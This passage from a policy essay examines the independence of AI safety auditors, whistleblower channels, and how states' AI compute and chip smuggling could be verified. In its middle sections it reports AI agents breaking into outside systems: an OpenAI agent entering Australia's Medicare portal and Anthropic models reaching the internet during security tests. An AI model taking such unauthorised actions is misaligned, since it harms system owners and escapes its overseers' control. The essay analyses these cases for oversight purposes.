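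Refusing fees doesn't remove an auditor's dependence on the companies it audits. METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's reports also get their value from this access, which a company can withdraw if it dislikes a report.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. It has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and it has admitted that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

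The facts in this criticism come mostly from METR itself, and they matter. But the conclusion goes too far, because METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including the weak monitoring and the threshold that Anthropic may have crossed. Still, METR agreed in each of these reviews that the risk was low, which could reflect either an honest finding or a reluctance to report anything worse. METR's independence will next be tested when it thinks the risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

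Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work, which may be useful but isn't an audit. OpenAI's protocols do include "cool off" periods and require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest.

Under a better arrangement, developers would fund audits without choosing the auditor. They could pay a levy to a public body, which would assign auditors for fixed terms. The auditor would then have no contract with the developer to lose, and the developer could not end the auditor's access early without explaining why to a regulator. The Accord does not require this arrangement, and it would need a law.

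### Staff who report problems

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Few people were better placed to judge, and a broken culture could lead to careless or flattering reports. His remark is therefore a reason to check the reports, but it doesn't identify a false statement in any of them.

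Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). His criticism concerns what the companies are doing more than whether they describe it accurately.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who speak up before resigning. It covers staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and forbids developers to retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to managers with power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and keep them informed about the investigation.

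American securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. At a listed developer such as Meta, this could cover someone who thinks the company is misleading investors about safety. It wouldn't obviously cover an employee who reports a danger that the company has described accurately.

An on-site auditor could give employees another way to report problems, but OpenAI's terms make this difficult. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors may ask to speak to more people, but an employee can't quietly raise a concern with them.

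Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. But a manager like Shell's van de Vijver would probably not have told an auditor about "reserves manipulation" if the auditor had to inform the company before publishing it.

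### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was therefore between 63 and 121 days. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

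Part of such a delay may pass before the company itself notices the problem, and an auditor can help most with that part. Anthropic had a similar delay. It scanned roughly 141,000 records for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, and disclosed three break-ins in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in that had happened about seven months earlier, in January. METR had not yet begun to read the records, so preparing them for an outsider was enough to expose the gap.

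Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but one of Anthropic's own models did the review. An auditor could check a random sample of the unflagged records for anything the scan missed.

An auditor with similar access at OpenAI in June might have found the Medicare breach within days, or prompted OpenAI to find it, but might not have been free to tell Australia. Under the terms that Transluce later accepted, an assessor can take a disagreement with OpenAI to its executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If the agent had been running on an internal-only model, Transluce could not have published the finding.

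California's reporting deadline might not have helped either. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it defines such incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects probably falls outside that definition, and a report to California would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

Future agreements should therefore set a deadline for the developer to notify the owner of any system its model has broken into. If the developer misses the deadline, the auditor should be free to tell the owner directly. The notice would need to include only what happened and which system was affected, so the developer could keep its training methods secret.

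## Checking what states say about their AI compute

Australia could demand an explanation from OpenAI, and regulators can order companies to hand over records, but governments have no such power over each other. No agreement in force obliges a state to let outsiders check how much computing power it has or how that power is used. Outsiders therefore learn about a country's AI compute mostly from its companies, its chip suppliers and intelligence agencies.

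A state might exaggerate its compute to attract investment, reassure allies or persuade a rival that it can't win a race. If governments ever negotiated shares of computing power based on existing capacity, each would also gain by raising its reported capacity beforehand, as the Gulf states may have done with their oil reserves. A state might hide compute to surprise a rival, stay below an agreed limit or protect its suppliers. Protecting suppliers matters for China because the United States bars the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, to China, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that had these chips could lose its supply by admitting it.

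### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It reported a cost of less than $6 million, which covered only the official training run. DeepSeek also said it used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the older Hopper generation for the Chinese market.

The two figures are consistent. Running 2,048 chips for eight weeks takes about 2.75 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.5 million at a rent of $2 an hour. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by the researcher Will DePue, estimates from V3's size and training data that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips. The estimate supports DeepSeek's chip count but isn't fully independent of it, because it relies on DeepSeek's own figure for how much data it used, which outsiders can't check.

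The stated cost was therefore probably about right for what it covered. But a company that trains one model on 2,048 chips can own many times that number, and the dispute is about which other chips DeepSeek had.

In December 2025 the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went to data centres in countries that allowed their sale, passed an inspection there, and were then sent to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called it "far-fetched". Two months later, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data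 centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the government got this information.

DePue found evidence that outsiders can examine. A model's weights start as random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of the original pattern. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so DePue could search for the chip that would have produced the pattern. V3 matched the Hopper generation, and the two V4 models, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell.

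The matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. In a search this large, chance should produce a match of up to about 8 standard deviations, and the best matches for the six Chinese models that pointed to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The results don't implicate every Chinese developer, since the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and three others still matched Hopper.

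However, the pattern identifies only the chips that created the starting numbers. DeepSeek very probably trained V4 on the same chips, but Unemployment Labs acknowledges that this is an inference. It also acknowledges that the pattern can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, so the claim about Inner Mongolia still depends on the official's word. The method also can't tell an H800 from other Hopper chips, so it can't fully confirm what DeepSeek disclosed about V3.

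DePue estimates that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, though the number could be anywhere from 750 to 6,000. At about $70,000 each, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140 million to $175 million. That is the price of buying newer chips for a different model, whereas the V3 figure was roughly the cost of renting chips for a few weeks, so the difference doesn't show that DeepSeek lied about V3.

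Nobody can use this method on a model whose developer keeps it secret, as a military developer probably would. Even for public models, reliable information about hardware is rare. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that few developers had disclosed which hardware they used for training.

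### Chips that disappear from the records

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers that contained Nvidia chips. Huang had not publicly acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

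Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's sales records therefore may not show who ended up with a chip.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang learned of that investigation in 2024. During a site visit, Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still boxed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Inspectors can't count the chips in boxes they aren't allowed to open, but the refusal doesn't prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

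Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying in earlier assurances. Huang replied that they were not lies and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its documents. Whether Nvidia misreported or made an honest mistake depends on what its managers knew, as it did at Shell. Either way, a verification system that relied on Nvidia's records would depend on a company that earns more when it sells more chips.

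Purchases by other buyers have raised similar doubts. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two American customers had Chinese owners, and *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported purchases by universities that the United States had blacklisted. A Ukrainian news report, *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. The estimate is necessarily rough because the trade is concealed, but even if the true number were a quarter of that, anyone who added up China's compute from official sales would miss half a million chips and credit them to other countries.

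Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. One investor told AFP that American controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a customer in Shenzhen can legally use chips in Malaysia remotely. Scott cited reports of such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). New American rules will curb access to overseas data centres as well as chips, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

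When chips are rented across borders, it is unclear which country's compute they belong to. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents could count towards either country's total, or both. An agreement between states would have to settle how to count rented chips before anyone checked the figures. Otherwise, two honest governments could publish contradictory totals.

### A data centre with 50,000 chips

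Suppose a state declares a data centre that uses 100 megawatts of electricity. Blackwell chips draw up to 1,000 or 1,200 watts each, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Allowing 2 kilowatts per chip for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling gives

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 50,000 chips

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the whole site performs

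50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

It therefore takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York.

Suppose the state uses a tenth of the chips for a project it doesn't declare. Those 5,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in the same 58 days, enough to train a model at the EU's threshold. They would need about 579 days to reach 10^26. A limit of 10^26 would be much easier to enforce than one of 10^25, because the other side would have ten times as long to notice the project.

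An outsider who knows only how much power the site uses can't detect the missing tenth. If the assumption of 2 kilowatts per chip could be off by 20 per cent either way, the site might hold between about 42,000 and 62,500 chips. An inspector who counts 50,000 chips could also miss it. If the logs list 9 × 10^25 operations for the 58 days, 45,000 chips could have done that work at 40 per cent utilisation, but so could all 50,000 at 36 per cent, which is an ordinary figure. To tell the two apart, the inspector needs evidence of what the individual chips were doing.

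### What each check can find

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Verifiers have to confirm that a state has described its declared work accurately and make sure that it isn't doing other work in secret. Most checks are better at one of these tasks than the other.

| Check | What it can detect | What it may expose | How ready it is |
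|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Customers and orders | Records exist, but resale and smuggling leave gaps |
| Satellite images and power use | Large sites and their approximate size | Little that isn't already visible | Available now, but imprecise |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Site layout and secret government work | Technically simple, but needs consent |
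| Devices on chips or networks | Where chips are or what they are doing | Models, data and code, if the device is insecure | Partly available, but not secure enough between rivals |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Models, data and code | Needs more research and computers that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false logs | Unrelated secrets and the source's identity | Available now, but hard to rely on |

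**Production and sales records** are a good place to start because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The records can give an upper limit on how many of those chips exist. They can't show where a resold chip is now, and they leave out chips from China's own factories, a gap that will matter more as China relies less on Nvidia.

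Satellite images can help find a 100-megawatt site without the host's permission, because a site that size needs large buildings, cooling equipment and a strong power supply. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. The images can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

**Monitoring devices** could fill part of that gap. Security features inside a chip could record what it does, network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure each server's power use. Taps and sensors could be added to chips already in use, but using built-in security features might mean replacing chips that lack them. In the example, sensors might show that 50,000 chips were under heavy load while the logs accounted for only 45,000.

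Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips. The tool might help an American company find stolen chips, but China has no reason to trust an American device inside its data centres. Russia, Iran and Venezuela objected even to an American consultancy that wanted to assess their oil production. Two rivals would have to build or inspect any device together, and each would worry that the other had hidden something in it.

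**Re-running work** means repeating a random sample of the declared calculations to see whether they give the same results. If 1 per cent of the logged pieces of work were false, and any false piece would fail the check, 300 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The samples have to come from a complete record that the state can't change later.

Training is difficult to repeat exactly because each step depends on the ones before it and a small change in software can alter the result. If one honestly reported piece in 1,000 failed the check, a programme that tested 100,000 pieces a year would raise 100 false alarms. The parties would have to agree beforehand how to investigate them. Otherwise, honest states would face repeated accusations, and a dishonest one could blame every failure on a technical fault.

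**Interviews and whistleblowers** need no new technology, and they can lead inspectors to a site that nobody declared. Their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 50 people know, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent. With 10 people, it is 18 per cent. But the chances aren't independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence will usually frighten the others too. Whistleblowers therefore need protection from the state even more than from their employer.

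Intelligence agencies can also look for hidden sites without anyone's consent. But they often can't reveal their sources, so other countries have to decide whether to believe them, as with the American official's claim about DeepSeek.

Baker and colleagues recommend combining several checks that work largely independently. If six such checks each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But monitoring devices can report only on the chips they are attached to. If smuggled chips were hidden in a secret building and only three of the six checks could detect them, the chance of missing them would rise to 12.5 per cent.

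### Inspection and secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and that inspectors sent to find out might also spy. There were other disagreements, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

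Inspecting AI data centres may also expose secrets. One building may serve ordinary customers, a company's secret research and an intelligence agency. An inspector who checks how the chips are connected and how busy they are may also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and where its weak points are. Oil auditors see valuable secrets too, but reservoir maps aren't usually kept with a government's military plans.

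Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. An AI system that is good at spotting a prohibited training run is also good at working out other secrets from the same data. A state that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. That demand makes the state more fearful.

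Some safeguards could weaken this cycle. The parties could agree in advance on the question an inspection may answer, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, and design the equipment to report only that answer. They could delete the underlying data after a fixed time and let the inspected state examine everything that leaves the building. They could also run sensitive calculations in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests.

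These measures are promising, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined government. The latest chips already let two parties run an agreed test on a model without showing each other their private data, but the board doubts that this protection is secure against all states. An agreement that depends on it should therefore exempt the most sensitive sites from routine inspection at first, even though this will make them harder to verify.

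### Optimists and sceptics

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are among the optimists. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, and still conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. Even the optimists don't think the full system is ready:

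| Source | Reason for optimism | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Data-centre rules could be verifiable after five years of serious effort | They aren't verifiable today |
| Baker and colleagues | Every problem they identified has a plausible solution | States could probably get around the devices until research advances |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Some experts think checks built into hardware could be in mass production within two years | Others think they are impossible |
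| Daley | Large training runs need many chips and a lot of power, so they are fairly visible | Monitoring exposes secrets and can't create a shared interest in restraint |

Much of the disagreement is about politics. Harack and colleagues argue that verification lets states accept deals they would otherwise reject, because no state wants to hold back while another cheats. Daley replies that verification can't give states a shared interest in restraint if they don't already have one. Both can be right, depending on what each state expects from a race.

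Suppose a state values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 |
| Both race | 1 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 0 |

Without verification, the state is tempted to cheat and get 4 instead of 3. Now let d be the chance that its rival detects the cheating early and starts racing too, which leaves the cheater with 1. The expected value of cheating is

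4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 if d is above one third. Even quite imperfect verification could therefore be enough to keep the agreement going.

But suppose the state is ahead and expects to win an open race, so it values "both race" at 3.5. It then prefers racing to mutual restraint even if its rival would detect every violation (d = 100 per cent), so better sensors can't change its choice. That would change only if it came to see the race differently, for example because of evidence that the winner might lose control of its own AI, or if an offer made restraint worth more than 3.5.

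This objection is weaker against a more modest agreement. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without having to limit them. Both might want this advance notice if neither expected a small lead to last. A state confident of a lasting lead might refuse even this, since it would gain more from secrecy than from information about a rival that was behind.

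Inspectors could still arrive too late. In the example, the 5,000 undeclared chips finish a run of 10^25 operations in 58 days. Inspectors who came every 90 days might arrive a month after the state had trained the model and copied it elsewhere. Timely warning would require continuous monitoring or a rule that let inspectors visit at short notice.

States could start with a simpler system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before supplying the computing power. This would make large commercial training runs more visible, but it would not catch a state that used its own hidden chips.

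Governments and companies could also test the more ambitious devices before treaty negotiations begin. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that and wants short rounds of joint tests to measure, among other things, how often the equipment misses a violation, how often it raises a false alarm and what secrets it leaks. Negotiators would then have measured error rates, though they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.
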